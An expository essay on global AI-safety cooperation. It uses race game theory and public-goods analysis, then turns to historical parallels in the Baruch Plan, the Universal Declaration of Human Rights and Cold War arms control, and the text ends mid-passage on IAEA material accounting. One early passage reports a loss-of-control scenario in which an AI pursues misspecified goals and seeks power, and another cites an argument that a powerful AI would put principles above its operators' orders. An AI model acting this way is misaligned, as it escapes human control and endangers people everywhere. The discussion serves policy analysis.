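# Global cooperation on AI safety: earlier international agreements and the search for shared standards and values

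## What cooperation on AI safety requires

Global cooperation on AI safety is the joint attempt by governments, companies and scientists in different countries to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It borrows much from older efforts, such as the control of nuclear weapons, the repair of the ozone layer and the declaration of universal human rights. Since 2023, governments have met at summits, signed declarations and set up expert bodies. But no binding worldwide agreement limits the most capable AI systems, and governments disagree about what they will commit to and which values AI should follow.

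Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One model can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks by itself, whereas older AI systems did a single job, such as reading X-rays. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and scarce specialists, so only a few companies manage it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known American developers, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the main ones in China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the competition as one between two states because computing power and talent are concentrated in so few places. Several developers openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking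 on most or all economic and military tasks.

These models can be misused across borders. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid can use a model from any country, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. Accidents can also spread through the networks, markets and infrastructure that countries share. The most serious worry is loss of human control. In the scenario that *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes, developers would build a very powerful system to pursue goals by itself. They might specify the goals badly, or the system might learn different ones, and gaining power would help it achieve almost any goal. Such a system would endanger the country that built it as much as that country's rivals.

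Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from a race, based partly on data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. These figures measure opinion and show little more than that the worry has spread well beyond a fringe.

### Why shared fear may not be enough

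In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) identifies the obstacle: a firm that expects its competitors to keep going has little reason to hold back alone.

Governments can reason the same way without being reckless. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds an AI far beyond human ability, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance no better than loss of control. A government that puts its own survival first will build the AI, even though it knows that doing so risks everyone's survival.

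Economists describe the problem more generally in terms of public goods, which people can enjoy without using them up and which nobody can keep from others. A stable climate is a global public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company that makes its models safer pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing, so each company and country has a reason to free-ride by leaving the expense to others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already warned that safety research might be underfunded for this reason. A lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published also considers future generations, who have a stake in survival but no say in today's budgets.

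The label fits AI imperfectly. Blomquist and colleagues observe that techniques for making a model safer often make it more capable too, which gives states a motive to keep them secret. They also worry that calling safety everyone's responsibility could let the few who build frontier AI avoid their own. The idea of free-riding also understates the temptation in a race, because a country that skimps on safety saves money and may also overtake its rival.

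### Two countries, two games

Abraham and colleagues model that temptation with two countries that each choose either a steady pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Reaching AGI first is worth A, and coming second is worth B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the steady country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected harm of c.

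This example uses invented values of 14 for A, 2 for B, one quarter for x and 2 for c. If both countries stay steady, each expects 8, halfway between 14 and 2. A country that accelerates alone expects 9, which is three quarters of 14 plus one quarter of 2, minus the harm of 2. Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Expected harm of 2 | Country 2 steady | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
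| **Country 1 steady** | 8, 8 | 3, 9 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating, whatever Country 2 does. It gets 9 instead of 8 if Country 2 stays steady, and 6 instead of 3 if Country 2 accelerates. Country 2 faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 6, although each would get 8 if both stayed steady. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stay steady cannot solve it alone, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

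Raise the expected harm from 2 to 4 and leave everything else alone.

| Expected harm of 4 | Country 2 steady | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 steady** | 8, 8 | 1, 7 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

Accelerating against a steady rival now yields 7, less than the 8 from staying steady, so neither country wants to accelerate first. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still do the same, because accelerating then yields 4 and staying steady yields only 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, a good one in which both countries stay steady and a bad one in which both accelerate. Which one occurs depends on what each side believes about the other, so verification, the means of checking that others keep an agreement, can help a great deal.

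Narrowing the gap between winning and losing has the same effect as raising the perceived harm. If the harm stays at 2 but the winner gets 10 and the loser 6, perhaps because the winner shares the technology, two steady countries still expect 8 each, while a lone accelerator expects only 7. The dilemma holds as long as the extra gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than the expected harm, c. Governments can therefore try to change the harm that each side perceives, the gap between winning and losing, or how much of a lead a country gains by accelerating.

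Researchers disagree about which game the world is in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in steps. They lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, then the value of racing alone because a lead may not bring domination, and finally raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation brings benefits of its own. They end with a stag hunt. This conclusion is plausible, but the payoffs are based on their own judgments and so are not evidence for it. Their first revision leaves the dilemma intact, because the dangers of a mutual race do not remove the incentive to race alone. Removing that incentive requires racing alone to be dangerous too, or to bring smaller gains.

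Roussel and colleagues calculate how much states would have to fear losing control of AI before they would pause its development. In their model, when two states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little doubt that the technology is possible, a mutual pause becomes stable once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Pausing becomes the best choice regardless of what the rival does only when that ratio reaches about 8.9. When the states are unequal, the leader can prefer to pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking, a situation in which trust alone would not help.

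If the risk of disaster is low enough, there may be no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which, if no disaster occurs, two careless players each earn 2 per round and two careful players each earn 1. Both players do better overall by being careful only when the maximum risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. A government that believes the risk is well below such a threshold has no reason to want an agreement.

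Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously, with the danger growing as the leader gets further ahead of safety research. At low risk only racing is stable, at moderate risk both racing and restraint are, and at high risk only restraint is. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. Abraham and colleagues add that the usual deterrent, punishing cheating in the next round, may fail if the arrival of AGI ends the game.

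Different parts of AI policy may be different strategic games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Two governments might therefore be unable to agree on a treaty to limit a race, but agree fairly easily on a common testing procedure.

### How national efforts add up

With more than two countries, how their contributions combine also matters. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes the ways they can combine, and the economist Scott Barrett later applied these distinctions to world affairs in his book *Why Cooperate?*. The examples here come from Anomaly's (2009) review of that book.

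- **Sum of efforts.** Every contribution counts towards a total. Slowing climate change is an example: large emitters matter a great deal and Monaco hardly at all.
- **Weakest link.** The party that does least sets the result. The world is rid of polio only when every country is.
- **Best single effort.** The strongest contribution settles the matter. One country able to deflect an asteroid would protect everybody.

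Hirshleifer showed that free-riding does less damage in weakest-link cases, where the smallest contribution determines the outcome, than in cases where contributions simply add up. It does more damage where one best effort is enough. Laboratory experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, supported this. In a weakest-link case, no one can rely on the work of others, because a single failure makes the whole effort fail. When one party's effort is enough, as it might be in deflecting an asteroid, everyone can wait for someone else to act.

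Loss of control looks like a weakest-link problem. If one uncontrolled system could bring disaster on everyone, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. Abraham and colleagues build this into their model, in which the harm occurs as soon as either country accelerates. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that only the winner's precautions count, so a careful leader that finishes first protects the whole world. That is closer to a best-single-effort problem, and it gives a cautious country a reason to stay ahead. They concede that the loser might go on to build its own system, which would make safety a weakest-link problem again. Even so, fewer countries would have to cooperate than for polio eradication, because a country that cannot build frontier AI does not yet pose this risk.

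Hirshleifer's reassuring result applies only partly to AI safety, because it concerns parties who want the common good but are reluctant to contribute to it. A country that hopes to win a race by being the weakest link has a different motive.

Protection against misuse depends partly on the weakest link, because an attacker will pick the model with the laxest safeguards. It also depends on countries' combined efforts in disease surveillance and software repair, which, if done well, may partly make up for a lax developer elsewhere. National rules provide most of the protection against many ordinary accidents, such as the failure of an AI system in a hospital network, and Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear and aviation safety also began at the national level. Safety research comes closest to depending on the best single effort, because one laboratory's discovery could serve everyone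 if the laboratory shares it.

### What states and companies can sign

Agreements on AI come in forms that differ in whom they bind and in what a breach costs.

| Form | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Declaration**: a text that states endorse without taking on legal duties | Nobody in law; governments stake their word | Criticism and lost credibility |
| **Technical standard**: a published specification for building, testing or managing a system | Nobody by itself; a law, contract or customer may require it | Lost certification or sales, and penalties where a law requires compliance |
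| **Company commitment**: a developer's public promise about its own conduct | The company, usually in reputation only | Bad publicity, and legal action where national law allows it |
| **Treaty**: a written agreement between states, binding in international law once in force | The states that have joined | Claims by other parties and any remedies in the text |

Signing an agreement is better evidence of intent the more the agreement requires of its signatories. Roussel and colleagues take the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed in 2023, as a sign that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They may be right, but the declaration requires very little of those governments. Company commitments have a similar weakness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that OpenAI broke a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, and foreign governments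 have no way to enforce a promise of that kind.

Legal force also has limits. States can leave most treaties, and a treaty affects companies only once their governments turn it into national law. Many treaties have nothing like the trade sanctions that backed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Standards may hold without penalties, because firms and countries often gain from doing things the same way. Domestic rules can disappear quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a 2023 American order made developers of powerful models share safety details with the government, and that this oversight ended with the change of administration.

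### Words, rules and reasons

Governments can also agree on values at different depths, from shared words to shared rules of conduct to shared reasons. Suppose two governments endorse "human control" of military AI, but one means that an officer approves every strike and the other means that a ministry can switch the system off. They agree only on the words. They would agree on a rule of conduct if both committed to something definite, such as never letting a machine select a human target without an officer's approval. They would agree on reasons only if they accepted that rule on the same grounds, for instance because both hold that killing by machine violates human dignity.

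The two games require no more than the middle depth. A country will keep to the steady pace if it prefers the outcome, whatever its motive, and people with different moral or religious starting points can support the same principle, which philosophers call an overlapping consensus. Anomaly thinks public goods are appealing because everyone can recognise some outcomes as beneficial "regardless of their moral commitments". He objects to Barrett counting human rights protection as a public good, because people who regard a practice as a religious duty will see a ban on it as an evil. People can easily agree on the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe that would kill people in every country, whatever their moral commitments, but those commitments will affect how they think an AI model should answer a user about religion or politics.

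The two kinds of question cannot be entirely separated. Katzke and Futerman argue that an overwhelmingly powerful AI would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, and somebody must choose those principles. How long a rule lasts also depends partly on why it was adopted. If a government requires an officer's approval because targeting software makes mistakes, it may drop the requirement when the software improves, whereas a government that requires approval out of respect for human dignity will probably keep it.

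## Nuclear control fails and human rights are declared, 1945-1948

In the three years after the Second World War, governments at the new United Nations tried to agree on both rules and values. They negotiated over a plan to put atomic energy under international control but could not reach agreement. They also drew up a list of rights belonging to every human being, and no government voted against it.

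The nuclear talks began first. In December 1945, four months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union proposed a UN commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created it in January 1946. Only the United States had the bomb, so any agreement depended heavily on what it would offer. The State Department asked five consultants for a plan, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the official who supervised it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

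### An owner instead of an inspector

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan, a treaty banning the bomb with inspectors to enforce it. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out what a country intended to do with a lawful factory. By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research would struggle to recognise a factory that used a principle they didn't know.

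The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, mine and refine the ore, and build and run the plants that produced bomb material. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that no government could get ahead of it. Countries could still run research reactors, make medical isotopes and eventually generate power, under licence and with light inspection.

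Ownership made cheating easier to spot, because if only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine was a violation, whatever its purpose. The scheme also relied on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so controlling it meant controlling every later stage of production. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the ones on its soil, other countries would be warned and would still have plants of their own.

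As one safeguard, the consultants planned to supply countries with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is technically impossible.

### Who would go first

The Authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants, and finally explosives. The United States would disclose its secrets in roughly the same order. It would first give other governments enough theory to judge the plan, then give the Authority most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, and disclose the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that even the first disclosure might save a well-equipped rival up to a year in a five-year bomb programme.

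The plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as reprinted by Atomic Archive, said in its chapter on the transition that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would still be in a favourable position because it would have plants on its territory. This was a sensible reassurance to give Congress, but it gave the Soviet government good reason to be suspicious.

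President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining to private companies and put much more weight on punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for penalties for illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work or running dangerous projects without a licence. Under his plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate.

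Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of his speech, gives the plan's deadlines.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Early steps** | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium | Countries ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties work | The United States destroys them within three months |
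| **Peaceful atomic energy** | The Authority runs dangerous plants and licenses the rest | Countries keep their own programmes and exchange information |
| **Violations** | International penalties without a veto | National penalties, which countries write into law within six months; the Security Council veto remains |

The two sides moved closer on inspection. In July Gromyko still complained that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's archive showing that a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take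 routine decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment and still wanted the ban first.

On 30 December the commission adopted a report built on Baruch's proposals by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called it a triumph for the American plan. But the vote meant little without the support of the Soviet Union, which was racing to build its own bomb and could block the report in the Security Council. Gromyko told the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) that the Americans were postponing a ban indefinitely while continuing to produce bombs to put pressure on others. The plan had failed by early 1947, according to the US government history in OSTI's *International Control*.

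### Why nuclear control failed

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, blamed the order of steps in Baruch's plan. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining strengths were American ignorance of its research and its uranium. Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead with the agreement. Gromyko's proposal had the opposite fault, since the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them. It is hard to find a sequence that protects both sides when only one has the weapon.

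Inspection created a similar problem. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. Inspectors would learn where the Soviet mines and laboratories were, and the United States could use that information to bomb them. The worry had some basis, since several American generals favoured a preventive attack.

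Secrecy also distorted American views of what would happen if international control failed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to corner the world's uranium, so his critics could not properly test the estimate. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, so officials who believed Groves had had more reason to compromise than they realised.

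The veto was probably the least important issue, though it took up much of the public argument. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the Security Council's voting rules were. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both said so at the time. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to retreat.

Neither government may have wanted a deal. Quarrels over Poland and Iran, and the exposure of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946, had destroyed much of the wartime goodwill. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Baruch preferred no agreement to a compromise, because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin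 would never have given it up. That is a late recollection, but neither the Soviet nor the American programme slowed during the talks.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They doubt that better-informed policymaking could have saved the plan without a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of power between the two countries. Their argument is persuasive. Bad faith may best explain what happened in 1946, but the problems of sequence and inspection would have troubled even two sincere governments, so they matter more to anyone trying again. If Stalin preferred having a bomb to a world in which nobody had one, the two countries were not in an assurance game, and reassurance would not have persuaded him.

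Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote their study with AI and other powerful technologies in mind, are somewhat encouraged by how far the idea of international control got. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history and formally offered to give it up, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. The shock of the bomb and a war that had discredited ordinary politics made the offer possible. But the support was shallow. Some hard-headed officials backed international control because it was popular, or because they expected Moscow to be blamed if talks failed, and they dropped it quickly. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had also shut sceptical members of Congress out of his early diplomacy, and they undermined him. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into a single case. When most countries did accept nuclear limits, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of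 1968, they relied on inspection and left the existing arsenals in place.

### Agreeing on rights without agreeing why

The UN Charter of 1945 mentioned human rights but did not list them. A Commission on Human Rights under Eleanor Roosevelt, the widow of the wartime US president, began work on a list in early 1947. UNESCO, the UN's new agency for education, science and culture, sent a questionnaire to thinkers in many countries to find out whether the world's philosophies had enough in common to support such a list.

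The replies did not reveal a shared theory. Mohandas Gandhi wrote that rights come from duties well performed. The Chinese philosopher Chung-Shu Lo explained that Chinese traditionally had no word for "rights", although Chinese thinkers had long accepted that people could overthrow an oppressive ruler. Benedetto Croce, an Italian liberal, thought critics had already discredited the theory of natural rights behind earlier declarations. A UNESCO committee nevertheless compiled a list of rights that it believed people from these traditions could accept. Most replies came from Europe and North America, so they were weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than UNESCO wanted, and Roosevelt's commission made little use of them.

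In his introduction to the published replies, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain explained how such a list was possible. He described a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a set of rights. They replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain was certain that his own justification was the only sound one, but he saw no reason why that should prevent practical agreement with people who were just as certain of theirs. John Rawls and Cass Sunstein later developed related ideas.

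Maritain also saw that people who accept the same list of rights may still disagree about which right should give way when two conflict. To settle that, they need the reasons they agreed to leave aside.

### Drafting and voting

John Humphrey, a Canadian UN official, prepared the first draft after collecting constitutions and proposals from around the world, and the French lawyer René Cassin reworked it. The delegates then argued over almost every article. Brazil wanted the text to mention God as the source of human dignity. Peng-chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, objected that his country's large population had traditions of its own. The drafters in effect followed Maritain's advice. They left out God and dropped a phrase that traced rights to "nature", so Article 1 describes human beings as endowed with reason and conscience without specifying who or what endowed them.

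Other disputes could not be solved by leaving words out. Hansa Mehta of India objected to "all men" because some governments might take it literally, and Article 1 now begins with "all human beings". Latin American delegates pressed for rights to work, education and social security alongside the older civil liberties. Delegates from Muslim-majority countries disagreed about whether Islam allowed people to change their religion. The Saudi delegate opposed that right, while Pakistan's foreign minister cited the Quran to defend it.

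The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Paris on 10 December 1948, by 48 votes to 0 with 8 abstentions. Six abstentions came from the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. The Soviet bloc complained that the text did too little to oppose fascism and make economic rights real, and that it intruded on national sovereignty. Saudi Arabia also abstained, objecting to the articles on changing religion and on equal rights in marriage. So did South Africa, whose new government was beginning to build apartheid. It said the declaration went far beyond fundamental rights.

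A vote in favour was not strong evidence that a government would follow the declaration. Britain and France voted yes while ruling colonies whose people had little say in how they were governed, and the United States did so while its southern states enforced racial segregation.

### Whose values?

The best-known objection came before the vote, in the *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) by the executive board of the American Anthropological Association, written mainly by Melville Herskovits. The board asked how a declaration could apply to everyone without merely stating the values of Western Europe and America. It argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals means respecting cultures. It also argued that science has no method for ranking cultures, and that standards of right and wrong are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration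 based on one culture's standards would apply less well to the rest of humanity. The board had colonialism in mind, with good reason, since colonial powers had long justified their rule as a way to civilise others.

Other anthropologists replied within a year. Julian Steward pointed out that tolerance is itself a value, and that a rule of respecting every culture would seem to protect Nazi Germany too. The board had tried to leave room for opposing oppressive governments, but he thought this exception undermined its principle. Homer Barnett objected that the board was presenting moral views as science. Even if no science can rank cultures, as the board argued, it does not follow that people should respect them all. The board also treated each culture as if everyone in it agreed, although the people most in need of a right are often those whom their own society mistreats.

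Defenders of the Declaration also point to its drafters, who included Chang, Mehta and Charles Malik of Lebanon. This only partly answers the objection, since Chang and Malik had earned their doctorates at American universities, and most of Africa and much of Asia had no vote because they were still under colonial rule. Many countries borrowed from the Declaration in their constitutions after winning independence, which is a stronger answer. In 1999 the Association itself adopted a declaration in support of human rights.

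### Eighteen years to a treaty

The UN planned from the start to follow the Declaration with binding law. Governments disagreed about whether economic rights belonged in the same treaty as civil liberties, and eventually split them into two covenants. The General Assembly adopted both in 1966, eighteen years after the Declaration, and they came into force in 1976. Countries could ratify one covenant without the other. The United States has never ratified the covenant on economic and social rights, and China has signed but not ratified the one on civil and political rights.

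The Declaration had effects in the meantime. The governments that wrote the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950 took it as their starting point and later added a court to enforce the Convention. The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia had all abstained in 1948, but in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 they joined other governments in promising to act in conformity with the Declaration. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then publicly demanded that their governments keep that promise. These effects took time and depended on courts and on people willing to risk prison, so it is hard to say how much the text would have achieved alone.

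The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no legal force, which helped it pass. Eleanor Roosevelt told the General Assembly that it was neither a treaty nor a statement of legal obligation, so governments could vote for it without changing their laws. This doesn't fully explain the vote, because one day earlier the same Assembly had unanimously adopted the Genocide Convention, which was a treaty. But the convention dealt with a crime that no government would openly defend, and it did not require anyone to surrender weapons or military secrets.

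The atomic plan required this of two governments that did not trust each other. A country that cheated on atomic control might have become the only one with the bomb, whereas a country that endorsed the Declaration and ignored it harmed its own people but gained no military advantage over the other countries that endorsed it.

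## Arms control between rivals, 1963-1997

The United States and the Soviet Union made their first nuclear agreements in 1963, seventeen years after Baruch presented his plan. By then both had the bomb, and they had just come close to using it. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for days officials on both sides feared a nuclear war. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

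### The hotline

During the crisis, a message between the two leaders could take up to 12 hours to arrive, according to Smithsonian magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It used a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as backup. Machines at each end printed written messages, so there was no red telephone like the one later shown in films.

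Each government looked after its own end of the line and promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had suggested keeping the link for emergencies but saw no need to list them in advance. In 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Washington used the link to prevent Moscow from misreading the movements of American ships in the Mediterranean.

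The hotline agreement was easy to keep. It required neither side to give up weapons or admit inspectors, and neither could gain by cheating, because a government that neglected its end would lose its own best means of stopping an accidental war. The two countries modernised the link several times, most recently in 2008, when they also agreed to test it every hour.

### A test ban without inspectors

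A ban on nuclear tests was much harder, because a country that cheated might gain a better bomb. Public pressure for a ban came mostly from fear of fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached a Japanese fishing boat and probably contributed to the death of one of its crew. Kennedy also hoped that a ban would discourage other countries from building the bomb. He worried that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s.

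In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on all nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) But underground explosions and earthquakes can look alike on the instruments, and the American government wanted inspectors to visit the site when there was doubt. The scientists did not settle who would run the posts or who would decide when a visit was necessary.

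The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Much of the disagreement was over how many inspections each country would accept per year.

| Period | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| **Early 1960s** | 20 | Usually 3, but none from late 1961 |
| **December 1962 to spring 1963** | 8 to 10, though Kennedy would consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
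| **July 1963** | A partial ban that needs no inspections | None |

The Americans arrived at 20 inspections by proposing to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. The gap between the two sides later narrowed, partly through a misunderstanding. In December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept an American offer of two to four inspections, but Arthur Dean, the negotiator who had supposedly made it, insisted he had said eight to ten. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official American account, notes that Dean had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy minister without an interpreter.

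Better diplomacy might not have produced a full ban, even though three inspections and five are not far apart, because the two governments disagreed about more than the number. President Dwight Eisenhower had hoped that inspectors would open up Soviet society. Khrushchev thought they would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The same fear had complicated the talks on the Baruch Plan.

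The American government also faced opposition at home. New data from the late 1950s suggested that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data were wrong, but they strengthened the position of senators who wanted a system that nobody could evade. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, argued that the United States should compare the risk of an imperfect treaty with the risk of no treaty, and that the second was greater. Comparing those risks is a better test than asking whether a treaty can catch every violation, but the argument did not persuade the treaty's opponents in time to save a full ban.

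On 2 July 1963, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but also stopped insisting on a ban on all tests. Within weeks, negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Countries could detect these explosions from outside one another's territory, for example by sampling the air for radioactive debris, so they did not need inspectors. The treaty left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on how to check for them.

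The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, which was a large gain for public health. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. Some of those tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, possibly in breach of the treaty. National Security Archive (2013) describes how Washington and Moscow avoided criticising each other publicly for these leaks. A ban on all tests, which countries began signing in 1996, is still not in force.

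### The bargain over who may have the bomb

The superpowers found it easier to agree about other countries' weapons than about their own. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, and the United States feared a Chinese one. In August 1962 Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, told the Soviet ambassador that both their nations would be better off if none of these other countries developed nuclear weapons.

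The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this shared interest into a bargain with the rest of the world. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This definition covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons, but they must not help others to get them, and they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, meaning checks that it uses nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In return, it has a right to civilian nuclear technology and to share in exchanges of equipment and knowledge.

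The bargain is unequal. A country without the bomb must bring its safeguards agreement into force within eighteen months of starting to negotiate it, while the countries with the bomb have no deadline for disarming, or even for starting to. Non-nuclear countries accepted this partly because many of them feared a nuclear-armed neighbour more than they resented the great powers. They limited the treaty to 25 years at first, and in 1995 they agreed to make it permanent.

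Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because building a bomb is expensive and American and Soviet alliances protected many countries that might otherwise have built one. The treaty was least effective at restraining the countries that most wanted the bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

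### Counting uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the safeguards. Its basic method resembles an audit. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors then count the fuel rods and containers, measure samples, and compare the results with the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. Between visits, cameras record the storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors also compare the building with its declared design, because new pipes or an extra hall may be signs of a hidden purpose.

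The main calculation is simple:

*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

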